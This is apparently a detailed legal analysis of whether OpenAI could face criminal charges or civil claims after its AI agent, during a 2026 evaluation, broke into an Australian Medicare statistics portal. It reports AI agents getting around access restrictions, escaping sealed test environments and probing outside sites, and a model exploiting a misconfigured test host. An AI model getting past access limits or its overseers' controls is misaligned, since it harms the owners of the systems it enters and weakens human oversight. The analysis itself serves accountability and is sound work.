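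Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent "may intentionally be doing something", its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". American attribution rules are otherwise more favourable to prosecutors than Australia's. A federal court can convict a company of a crime that any employee, however junior, committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A prosecutor would not need to prove that a senior manager was involved or that the company had a bad culture. But the rule still requires a human employee to have committed the crime, and the agent is not one.

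Some American courts have also combined what different employees knew to decide what their company knew. A federal appeals court approved this approach in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals. If one OpenAI engineer knew that the agent had a live internet connection and another knew that similar agents tried to get around access limits, their combined knowledge would show that a break-in was possible, but not that OpenAI intended one.

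Prosecutors have precedents involving people who released software that went on to cause harm. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note to clients (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. It also cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a car owner alleged that a remote software update had caused unintended damage. The court held that the owner had adequately alleged intent.

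Neither case makes up for the lack of evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agent to enter the portal's internal files. Robert Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and the court held that this intention was enough, even though he did not mean to cause the damage. Porsche likewise meant to send its update to the car.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present text. His view is consistent with Department policy, under which prosecutors should be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. For the portal, they would need a defendant who knew on 18 June that the agent had gone beyond the public pages. Bailey also doubted that amending the law for AI would necessarily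 help, because computer crime statutes are supposed to be technology-neutral.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks a case is more plausible. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent then caused substantial damage to other companies, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of its developer. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that running a highly capable model with its safeguards off while it is connected to outside networks could support a charge under (a)(5)(B).

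In that provision, "recklessly" applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A researcher who carelessly gave the agent a live connection may have been reckless about everything that followed without having intentionally accessed anything. Cohen and colleagues were also writing about a test in which OpenAI had asked its models to exploit software flaws. The portal task was to look up public spending, which makes a break-in harder to foresee, and the agent is not known to have done damage of the sort Zweiback describes.

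### Whether earlier incidents prove knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks AI companies can no longer claim they did not know what their agents could do. He told Johnson that only the organisation behind "the very first" incident could make that claim, and that after a second, third or fourth, a company would at a minimum know about the danger.

The date of the portal entry seriously weakens this argument. Kajunju spoke in October, after months of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, about a month before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Some of OpenAI's agents had probed other sites in the spring, but no published evidence shows that staff knew this at the time. On the public record, OpenAI can therefore claim the position of Kajunju's first organisation. His argument is much stronger for anything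 its agents did from late July onward.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, could change this. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The opening allegations do not date these incidents, but if staff noticed even a few break-ins before 18 June, OpenAI could no longer say that the portal break-in was the first it knew of.

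The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, which could include 18 June, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the testing environment. A prosecutor would have to prove whether OpenAI ignored the signs, which would mean somebody had noticed them, or missed them, which would be carelessness at most.

Even proof of earlier incidents might not establish intent, because a company can know that agents sometimes break in without intending the next break-in. In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2), partly to protect people who accidentally access someone else's files. A prosecutor could respond that a company intends a break-in if it repeats an experiment while almost certain that one will result. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI was close to that certain in June.

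### How federal officials plan to use their powers

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, 16 days before the portal entry. According to Cohen and colleagues, it directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order specifically mentions people who use agents to obtain data that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. That description does not fit a search for medical spending figures. An executive order also cannot remove an element of the offence.

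Kash Patel, director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, described a narrower target, telling a congressional hearing in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", Tucker reports. He also said the government could not punish people who had built something lawfully if a criminal later took and changed it. The portal breach fits neither description, since OpenAI had no known criminal purpose and no outsider took its model. Patel's emphasis on purpose suggests that the breach would be a low priority. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. No federal charge over the portal had become public by early December.

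Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended a break-in. Ohm suggested this power to the Senate as one basis for holding AI companies accountable. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

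In a deception case, the FTC would compare what OpenAI told customers about its safeguards with what the company did. The portal breach could be evidence, but Services Australia would not be the obvious victim, because it was not a customer relying on those statements. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates the order.

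The White House has otherwise relied on voluntary promises. According to Roll Call, AI executives signed a commitment to controls and audits on 29 September, and Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These steps may prevent another breach, but they do not affect liability for the June breach.

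### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state alleges violations of its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI wanted its agents to hack anyone.

California's complaint focuses on the attack on Hugging Face. California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The complaint also mentions intrusions into "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". If that phrase includes the portal, it is inaccurate on the evidence so far, because the portal holds aggregate statistics. California still has to prove its allegations.

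California is seeking court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices and civil penalties of up to US$2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum penalty for both defendants together would be US$400,000. The maximum could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for each customer OpenAI had misled.

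None of the penalties would go to Australia. The suit may still help the Commonwealth, because California can use it to demand internal documents, some of which might show what OpenAI's staff knew before 18 June. Getting them may take time, because the state complains that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

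Other states are using similar laws. According to MLex (2026), Alabama's attorney general is investigating OpenAI and joined 14 other Republican attorneys general in asking the company to preserve documents. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told MLex that a state might build a false-advertising case. Like an FTC case, such a case would concern what OpenAI promised its customers more than what its agent did to Services Australia.

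### Suing under the CFAA

The CFAA also allows a victim to sue for compensation. It defines a "person" to include a governmental entity, so the Commonwealth could probably bring a claim in an American court. The claim would have to meet one of five conditions, and the only realistic one is a loss of at least US$5,000 within a year.

"Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system. At US$100 an hour, 50 hours of staff time would reach the US$5,000 threshold, and the forensic investigation has probably taken much longer. OpenAI could object to paying for the vulnerability to be fixed, because the statute covers the cost of returning a system to its condition before the offence, and the portal was already vulnerable then. Services Australia could more easily claim the cost of finding out what the agent did.

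The Commonwealth would have to sue within two years of the breach or of discovering the damage. The safe deadline is 18 June 2028, although the Commonwealth could argue that the two years began only in September 2026.

The larger obstacle is that a claimant has to prove a violation of the CFAA, including intentional access. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, but the same evidence is missing. The Commonwealth could not avoid this requirement by arguing that OpenAI had built the agent carelessly, because the CFAA bars claims under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking, but a later law would not ordinarily apply to a breach in June.

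### California's ban on blaming the AI

A claim under California's ordinary civil law would avoid the CFAA's intent requirement. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, became law in October 2025 and was in force by the time of the breach. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and it bars them from arguing, as a defence, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI did all three, so it could not avoid liability simply by saying that the agent chose to break in.

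The California Legislature's analysis of the bill gives the example of an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient. The developer might argue that it did not cause the patient's injury because the system acted independently. Legislators wanted to rule out that argument because it might let developers escape liability more easily as their systems became more autonomous.

AB 316 does not make OpenAI liable for everything its agents do. In a negligence claim, the Commonwealth would still have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss for which the law allows compensation. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI could argue that Services Australia was partly to blame for running a vulnerable server.

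Foreseeability would probably be the main dispute. OpenAI could not argue that it is not responsible because the agent acted by itself, but it could call an expert to testify that in June 2026 no careful developer would have expected a question about medical spending to end in a break-in. Both arguments rely on the agent's unexpected behaviour, and judges will have to distinguish between them. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) calls the prohibition on the first argument "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

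AB 316 would help the Commonwealth only if the court applied California law. A California court might decide that Australian law should govern harm to a server in Australia, and an Australian court would ordinarily apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred. The Commonwealth could argue that the wrong occurred in California, where OpenAI designed and supervised the evaluation, but the agent's instructions took effect on the portal's server in Australia. AB 316 also does not apply to criminal charges, so OpenAI could still tell a jury that no human intended the agent to act as it did.

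## Building a negligence claim

The Commonwealth could sue OpenAI for negligence without proving that anyone at the company intended the break-in or knew about it. A court would ask whether OpenAI owed the Commonwealth a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach caused a loss that the law compensates. The evidence of carelessness is already fairly good. The duty and the loss are harder to establish, because the agent injured nobody and, as far as anyone knows, broke nothing.

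### Which courts and which country's law

The Commonwealth could sue in the Supreme Court of a state or territory. In New South Wales, for example, a plaintiff may serve a claim on a company overseas if a civil wrong caused damage at least partly in Australia. OpenAI could ask the court to halt the case, but under *Voth v Manildra Flour Mills* (1990) it would have to show that the court was a clearly inappropriate place to hear the claim. That would be difficult because the claimant, the people who repaired the portal and probably the server are all in Australia.

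Courts ordinarily apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, which the parties could dispute here. In *Voth*, Australian companies blamed an accountant in Missouri for a tax loss, and the High Court held that the wrong had occurred in Missouri, where he did the work. OpenAI would argue that any wrong here likewise occurred in California, because its staff ran the evaluation from there.

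*Distillers v Thompson* (1971) suits the Commonwealth better. A British company had supplied a drug containing thalidomide that reached patients in New South Wales without a warning. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australian courts, held that the complaint had in substance arisen in New South Wales. Services Australia's complaint is that the agent's instructions took effect on its server, so an Australian court would probably apply Australian law.

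The states and territories have separate negligence statutes. If the server was in Canberra, where Services Australia has its head office, the Civil Law (Wrongs) Act 2002 (ACT) would apply. Its tests for breach and causation closely match those in the Civil Liability Act 2002 (NSW), which has produced much of the case law.

Californian law would not clearly be better for the Commonwealth. AB 316 would remove one of OpenAI's defences, but California's courts restrict claims for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not claim for lost trade alone.

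### Whether OpenAI owed a duty of care

The law firm Mallesons expects Australian organisations to be liable in many cases for what their AI agents do, particularly when the agents deal with customers or handle personal information. But Services Australia had no part in OpenAI's test, and no Australian court appears to have decided whether a company owes a duty of care to the owners of websites its agents visit.

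Courts commonly use the approach in *Caltex Refineries v Stavar* (2009) to decide whether a duty of care exists in a new situation. According to Mondaq's *Queensland Employer Held Liable To An Employee's Spouse* (2009), Mrs Stavar developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after washing her husband's work clothes, which were full of asbestos dust. The New South Wales Court of Appeal listed 17 considerations, including the foreseeability of harm, the defendant's control, the plaintiff's ability to protect itself, the nature of the hazard and the risk of unlimited liability. Judges weigh these considerations rather than simply counting them.

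OpenAI's control over the agent is a strong reason to find that it owed a duty of care. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers were supervising young offenders on an island in a harbour. The officers went to bed, and some of the boys took one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty because they had control of the boys and the danger to nearby boats was obvious. OpenAI had far more control over the agent, which ran on OpenAI's own computers, than the officers had over the boys.

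A question about Australian medical spending was always likely to lead the agent to a handful of government health sites. This weakens the argument OpenAI would make against a duty of care, that the agent could reach millions of websites and nobody could have known which owner to protect.

The type of loss is a more serious obstacle. Courts readily find a duty to avoid injuring people or damaging property, but they are cautious about pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. The cost of investigating the breach is probably pure economic loss, because the test file is not known to have impaired anything. The Commonwealth could argue that the file damaged the server, citing *R v Whiteley* (1991), in which an English court upheld a hacker's conviction for damaging computer disks by altering the files on them. But Whiteley had disrupted university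 computers.

The leading Australian case on purely financial losses is *Perre v Apand* (1999). Apand supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm in South Australia. The Perres' potatoes nearby stayed healthy, but Western Australia banned imports of potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of an outbreak, so the Perres lost a valuable market. The High Court held that Apand owed them a duty of care because it could have identified the growers at risk, they had no way to protect themselves, and the duty did not unreasonably restrict Apand's business.

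The Commonwealth was better able to protect itself than the Perres were, because it could have secured the portal. In *Woolcock Street Investments v CDG* (2004), the High Court rejected a claim by the buyer of a defective commercial building against the engineers, partly because the buyer could have protected itself when it bought the property. OpenAI would argue that any government with a publicly accessible server can be expected to defend it.

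Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI and did not know that a test was running. Stone notes that the user of an AI agent can decide how far to trust it, while the owner of a website that the agent reaches may have no such choice. A court could account for any poor security at Services Australia by reducing the damages, which seems fairer than denying that OpenAI owed a duty of care.

Judges also worry about making a defendant liable to an unknown number of people for an unknown amount. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October and expected to find more, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). Justice Michael McHugh explained in *Perre* that a large number of claims is not necessarily indeterminate. OpenAI's records identify the systems that its agents entered, so a court could limit the duty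 to the owners of those systems. It would probably refuse to compensate researchers who had to wait for statistics while the portal was repaired.

OpenAI could also argue that Parliament made unauthorised access a crime only for people who know they lack permission, and that a duty of care would undermine that choice. This argument is not very persuasive, since careless drivers often have to pay compensation for accidents that involve no serious crime. A duty also wouldn't take away any freedom OpenAI was entitled to, because it had no right to enter the portal's internal files. A court would probably recognise a duty to the owners of systems that OpenAI's agents enter, though this is the least settled part of the claim.

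### Whether OpenAI took reasonable care

Under section 5B of the New South Wales statute, a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution only if the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and a reasonable person in its position would have taken the precaution. The court considers how probable the harm was, how serious it was likely to be, how burdensome the precaution would have been and how useful the activity was to society.

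The Commonwealth would have to plead exactly what OpenAI should have done, not just that it had to keep its agents out of other people's servers. According to Mondaq, the New South Wales Court of Appeal said in a 2009 case about a rugby league club that courts must make specific findings about precautions, and that nobody should describe a duty as "ensuring" that an event will not occur.

Foreseeability depends partly on how the court describes the risk. It sounds far-fetched that an agent asked about medical spending would take over a function of a Medicare server, but quite likely that an agent would try to get past an access restriction to find an answer. A court would probably use something closer to the second description, because a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant could foresee exactly how the harm occurred.

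Tucker reports that OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". The law firm Thomson Geer warns that agents may behave differently when given similar inputs, which complicates questions of foreseeability and control. However, unpredictability can itself be a reason to take more care, such as by restricting what an agent can access.

OpenAI also had a warning from its own research. Its September 2024 safety report on a model called o1 described a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured interface on the system hosting the test and used it to get the answer. Because this was a hacking exercise, it is weaker evidence about a search for public figures, but it did show a model getting around an obstacle in a way its testers had not planned.

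The logs of earlier incidents are much more useful here than in a criminal case, even if nobody at OpenAI read them, because negligence also covers what a defendant ought to have known. A court might decide that a careful company would have read at least a sample of the logs, especially after staff had complained about monitoring.

A low probability of harm in each run would not necessarily excuse OpenAI. Suppose again that 20 runs in a million end in a break-in, and that each costs the victim A$300,000 (an invented figure). The total harm would be A$6 million, or A$6 per run. A precaution that cost A$1 per run and prevented most of the break-ins would be well worth taking. Courts make the same kind of comparison, though less precisely.

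The harm OpenAI could have foreseen was also worse than the harm that happened. OpenAI did not know in advance that its agent would enter a statistics server rather than one with patient records.

| Precaution | Burden on OpenAI | Would it have prevented the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving web pages from stored copies | Low for most published figures; some current figures would be missing | Yes, because nothing would have reached the live server |
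| Allowing only ordinary page requests | Low to moderate; some sites need other kinds | Probably, depending on how the filter worked |
| Alerting a person to suspicious requests | Moderate; somebody must be on call | Only if the alert came first and the person acted quickly |
| Stopping automatically after repeated refusals | Low, once staff define a refusal | Probably, if the portal's own refusals came before the entry |

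Toby Walsh, who thinks OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach, told Information Age that overseeing agents with internet access was "AI agent governance 101". Negligence does not require intent, so OpenAI's answer that it did not intend the actions is no defence. A better answer would be that Walsh was judging a June decision knowing what was reported in September, whereas a court has to assess the risk as it looked before the harm.

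Even so, Walsh is probably right about network limits. OpenAI was testing whether a model could find published information, and stored pages would have been enough for most of that work. Stored pages could miss figures that a reporting site produces only when a visitor asks for them, but OpenAI could have handled such sites separately, for example by letting the agent request only standard reports.

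Monitoring would have been more expensive. OpenAI spends more than US$500,000 a day reviewing old records, The News International reports, and a human would need 66 million years to read all 50 petabytes. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking each request as the agent sent it. OpenAI is already using AI to search the old records, and a similar system could have raised an alarm in June.

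A rule to stop the agent after a refusal would have been easy to add, but it would have had to allow for ordinary errors. Web pages often fail to load, and an agent that gave up at the first error would be nearly useless. The rule could instead have stopped the agent after, say, three clear refusals from the same site. That might well have ended this run if the blocks Albanese described were real refusals and not just error messages.

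Kwon told parliament that OpenAI had since introduced an "immediate intervention" system for agents capable of unauthorised actions, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Under section 5C, later improvements do not amount to an admission of liability, but the Commonwealth could still use them as evidence that the precautions were practical.

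OpenAI might also point out that its competitors had similar accidents. Common practice is relevant to what is reasonable, but an entire industry can be careless. The comparison may even hurt OpenAI. Tucker reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for one of its model's break-ins, and that Anthropic reviewed whether its models could reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Both accounts suggest that developers already thought some tests should be cut off from the internet, although neither company was simply looking up public statistics.

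On the published evidence, the Commonwealth would probably prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI could avoid that finding by showing that it had sensible limits and alarms in June and that they failed for a reason nobody could have expected.

### The caged tiger and dangerous things

Jack Nelson's comparison of an AI agent with a tiger in an unlocked cage is closer to negligence than to strict liability, because he blamed the owner for failing to lock the cage. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Traditionally, it made a tiger's keeper pay for the harm the animal did, however good the lock was. Several Australian jurisdictions have replaced that rule with ordinary negligence.

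English law had a similar rule for dangerous things other than animals. Under *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case from the 1860s, someone who kept a thing on his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped was liable for the damage when it did, even if he had been careful. If that rule applied to AI agents, the Commonwealth might not need to examine OpenAI's monitoring.

The High Court of Australia abolished the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* as a separate rule in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994). A contractor was welding in a building in Tasmania near cardboard cartons of Isolite, an insulating material that burns fiercely. The cartons caught fire, and the flames spread to cold rooms where General Jones stored frozen vegetables. Paterson's *Rylands v Fletcher into Negligence* explains that the majority considered the old rule too uncertain and held that ordinary negligence had absorbed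 it. Two judges dissented because they worried that neighbours would lose protection.

OpenAI is therefore not strictly liable for its agent. But *Burnie* also helps the Commonwealth, because the majority held that reasonable care becomes more demanding as the danger grows. For a very dangerous activity, the standard can be "so stringent as to amount practically to a guarantee of safety". Paterson thought this could come close to strict liability, and that if precautions cannot make an activity safe, simply carrying it out near other people may be negligent.

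The High Court's account of the danger fits the portal breach rather well. Welding is an ordinary job and cartons are harmless until something ignites them, but the combination was dangerous. Similarly, an unreleased model without its usual safeguards might be quite safe on an isolated computer, and a live internet connection is safe for most software, but giving that model a connection created the risk.

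It is less clear that the combination was dangerous enough to justify the highest standard. The Isolite fire destroyed a large quantity of goods, while the agent added a small file to a statistics server. A court would have to consider what such agents could do, and the best evidence would be OpenAI's evaluations of its model's hacking ability. If those evaluations showed that the model could break into well-defended systems, OpenAI would have trouble justifying a live connection with little supervision.

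*Burnie* could also stop OpenAI from blaming a contractor. The port authority was liable for its welder's carelessness because it owed a non-delegable duty, which requires a defendant to ensure that whoever does the work takes care. If an outside firm designed the Medicare evaluation, the Commonwealth could argue that OpenAI owed the same kind of duty. The High Court's reasoning concerned occupiers who allow dangerous activities on their premises, so a judge would have to extend it to computers. The decision remains the law, although lawyers were still debating it in connection with fracking two decades later, as the University of Melbourne's *The Rylands rule and fracking; 20 years since Burnie Port* records.

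### Why the agent is not like an employee

Vicarious liability makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. If it applied to software, it would help the Commonwealth, because OpenAI could not defend itself by proving that it had supervised the agent carefully.

*Bird v DP* makes it very difficult to hold OpenAI vicariously liable for the agent's actions. A man sued the Catholic Diocese of Ballarat over sexual abuse by a priest, who was not an employee. The Victorian courts held the diocese liable because the relationship was "akin to employment", but the High Court ruled that this was not enough. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 326* (2024) summarises the test as whether the wrongdoer was an employee, and whether the wrong occurred in the course of that employment. The majority accepted that this limit could be harsh, but left it to parliaments to extend liability.

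If vicarious liability does not extend to a priest who represented the diocese, it certainly does not extend to a computer program. OpenAI's control of the agent does not change this. Lander & Rogers' *The High Court affirms vicarious liability is limited to employment relationships* notes the court's view that control or risk should not create vicarious liability, because the doctrine makes one person answer for another's liability. The agent has no liability for OpenAI to answer for.

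The High Court distinguished vicarious liability from the law of agency, which treats an agent's authorised acts as the acts of the person who authorised them. Even if a court treated an AI agent as a legal agent by analogy, the Commonwealth would have to show that the break-in fell within the authority OpenAI had given it.

The Commonwealth does not need either doctrine to hold OpenAI responsible for its software. Astris Law gives the example of Trivago, a hotel comparison website that the Federal Court ordered to pay A$44.7 million in penalties for misleading conduct, partly involving its ranking algorithm. The algorithm was part of how Trivago ran its business, so the court did not have to decide whether it resembled an employee. That was a consumer law case that did not require proof of negligence, but the Commonwealth could likewise treat the agent as something OpenAI used.

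Vicarious liability covers OpenAI's human employees. If a researcher carelessly gave the agent a live connection, or an engineer carelessly ignored an alarm, OpenAI would be liable for that person's negligence. The Commonwealth should plead this alongside its claim that the company's own systems were careless, and include any argument about a non-delegable duty from the start. In *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), the High Court of Australia refused to let the plaintiff rely on such a duty on appeal because he had neither pleaded nor tested its factual basis at trial, according to the catchwords on the court's page for the case.

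### Whether the carelessness caused the loss

Section 5D requires the Commonwealth to prove that the harm would not have occurred without the negligence. This is easy to prove for network limits, because an agent that can only read stored pages cannot write to a live server. For alerts, it depends on how long the agent took to get into the server after it was first blocked, which nobody has published. A person alerted at the first block could hardly have stopped the breach if it came five minutes later, but might have prevented it if the agent took three hours.

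Even an alert sent after the breach could have reduced the cost of investigating it. OpenAI would have known about the breach in June and could have told Services Australia then. Investigators would have had fresh server logs and less than a day of possible activity to examine, rather than the 84 days they faced by September. The Commonwealth could claim the extra cost as a separate loss if an expert could estimate it.

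The court must also decide whether OpenAI's liability should extend to each type of harm. As under the CFAA, the cost of the investigation is easier to claim than the cost of repairing a weakness that was already there. OpenAI might argue that it helped the agency by finding the weakness before a criminal did, and that is a fair reason not to charge OpenAI for the whole repair.

### What the breach cost and who should pay

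A negligence claim requires loss, and the Commonwealth may have trouble proving its loss. Stone asked people in government how much staff time the breach had taken, whether they had needed outside help and what other work had to wait. "Nobody could tell me," he wrote. A court can estimate a loss from imperfect evidence, but it needs some, such as time sheets and invoices.

The tabled documents at least show the kinds of work involved. Information Age reports that, besides the repairs, analysts worked overnight in an operations centre and penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by trying to break in, helped confirm the vulnerability. All the figures in this example are invented.

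| Item | Spent | Recoverable | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff: 1,500 hours at A$100 | A$150,000 | A$120,000 | 300 hours went on briefing ministers and answering parliament |
| Outside forensic firm: 400 hours at A$400 | A$160,000 | A$160,000 | None |
| Repairs and hardening | A$90,000 | A$20,000 | A$70,000 went on fixing the old weakness |
| Total | A$400,000 | A$300,000 | |

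OpenAI would contest the claim for staff time most strongly, because the Commonwealth would have paid its employees anyway. In *Aerospace Publishing v Thames Water* (2007), the English Court of Appeal allowed such claims when diverting staff significantly disrupted the business. It was willing to assume that the employees would otherwise have earned their company at least as much as they cost. That assumption does not fit an agency that provides statistics for free. Services Australia would do better to show that it paid overtime, hired temporary staff or delayed a project at a measurable cost. OpenAI could object similarly to any claim for the Signals Directorate's time, since the Directorate is publicly funded partly to respond to cyber attacks.

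The next deduction would be for any weaknesses in the agency's own security. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, asks who is responsible for keeping government systems secure. In a negligence claim, both parties can be responsible. If the plaintiff's carelessness contributed to the loss, the court reduces the damages after comparing how far each side fell short of reasonable care and how much each contributed to the loss.

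A flaw in the portal does not by itself prove that Services Australia was careless, because even well-run systems have undiscovered flaws. The court would want to know whether a fix was already available, when anyone had last tested the portal and whether staff had ignored a warning. Forgetting to install an update from 2024 would be much stronger evidence of carelessness than having a flaw that nobody had known about.

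OpenAI should not get a reduction in damages just because the agency was slow to notice its email and confirm the vulnerability. The agent had entered the portal almost three months earlier, so those delays could not have contributed to the breach. They would matter only if they made the clean-up more expensive, and nothing published suggests that they did.

If the court put 25 per cent of the responsibility on Services Australia for missing a routine update, the A$300,000 would fall to A$225,000. At 10 per cent, the Commonwealth would receive A$270,000, and at 50 per cent, A$150,000. A court would be unlikely to assign half to the agency unless the agency had ignored a known problem, because OpenAI created the risk and had the best chance to stop it. The full A$300,000 would be less than OpenAI spends on one day of its records review.

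### Trespass and the privacy tort

A claim for trespass to goods, meaning direct interference with someone's possessions, would avoid the arguments about a duty of care and pure economic loss. The Commonwealth could say the agent interfered with its server. But OpenAI would argue that any interference was indirect, because many steps separated the researcher's request for spending figures from the file that appeared on the portal.

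Australian courts have said little about whether electronic signals can be a trespass. In *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim over unwanted emails that had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. An Australian court might take a broader view, but a small test file would be a poor basis for seeking one. Trespass to land fits even worse, since nobody from OpenAI entered the building.

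Since June 2025, Australians have also been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy under Schedule 2 of the Privacy Act 1988. Only individuals can bring this claim, so the Commonwealth cannot. A patient could not bring it either, because there is no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal information.

The privacy tort also requires intention or recklessness, so carelessness is not enough. Sparke Helmore notes that an individual might struggle to get evidence of what an AI company did or to prove recklessness. If an agent broke into a system that held patient records, the people affected could have a claim of their own, but they would need to find out what OpenAI's staff knew before the run.

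## Gathering evidence and deciding whether to prosecute or sue

By early December 2026 the Australian government had reviewed its own handling of the breach but had not said whether anyone would prosecute or sue OpenAI. The law allows time to decide, because section 15B of the Crimes Act 1914 (Cth) sets no time limit for charging a company under section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, and the Commonwealth generally has six years to bring a negligence claim. Collecting evidence is more urgent, because records can disappear and OpenAI holds most of the important ones.

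### The taskforce, the review and the police

When Albanese announced the taskforce in September, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also ran a "rapid review". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists the other participants as Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and the Office of AI. None of them is a police force or a prosecutor, and Services Australia was helping to review an incident in which it was the victim.

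On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. PM&C has since published the report. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* mainly assesses whether the government is ready for such incidents. Its executive summary calls OpenAI's engagement since the first disclosure "constructive", but finds that OpenAI disclosed the breach too late and in the wrong way. It also criticises the government's own procedures, which were suited to malicious attacks and left agencies slow to consider the wider implications of this incident.

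The executive summary makes no finding on whether OpenAI committed an offence. Such a finding would have had little value as evidence in court, where witnesses and original records have to prove the facts.

The government has not announced a referral to the Australian Federal Police. Services Australia told Information Age in September that it would not comment on law enforcement while investigations continued. When a journalist asked at the press conference on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A confidential referral is still possible, and the police can open an investigation without one.

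Albanese cannot decide whether to prosecute. The police investigate and give their evidence to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, who decides independently of ministers. Albanese's promise of "legal consequences" was therefore a prediction about any criminal case, though the government can decide whether to sue.

### The evidence and who holds it

| Evidence | What it could establish | Who probably holds it |
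|---|---|---|
| The prompt, standing instructions and scoring rules | Whether staff told the agent to respect access limits, or rewarded it for getting past them | OpenAI |
| The agent's log | What it sent to the portal, what came back, and when | OpenAI |
| The run's permissions | Which tools and network access the agent had, and who approved them | OpenAI |
| Monitoring alerts | Whether a warning reached anyone before the run ended | OpenAI |
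| Staff messages | What individuals knew before and during the run | OpenAI |
| Server logs, file permissions and terms of use | What the agent did, and whether the files were restricted data | Services Australia |
| Old copies of the portal's web pages | What the public interface invited visitors to do | Public web archives |

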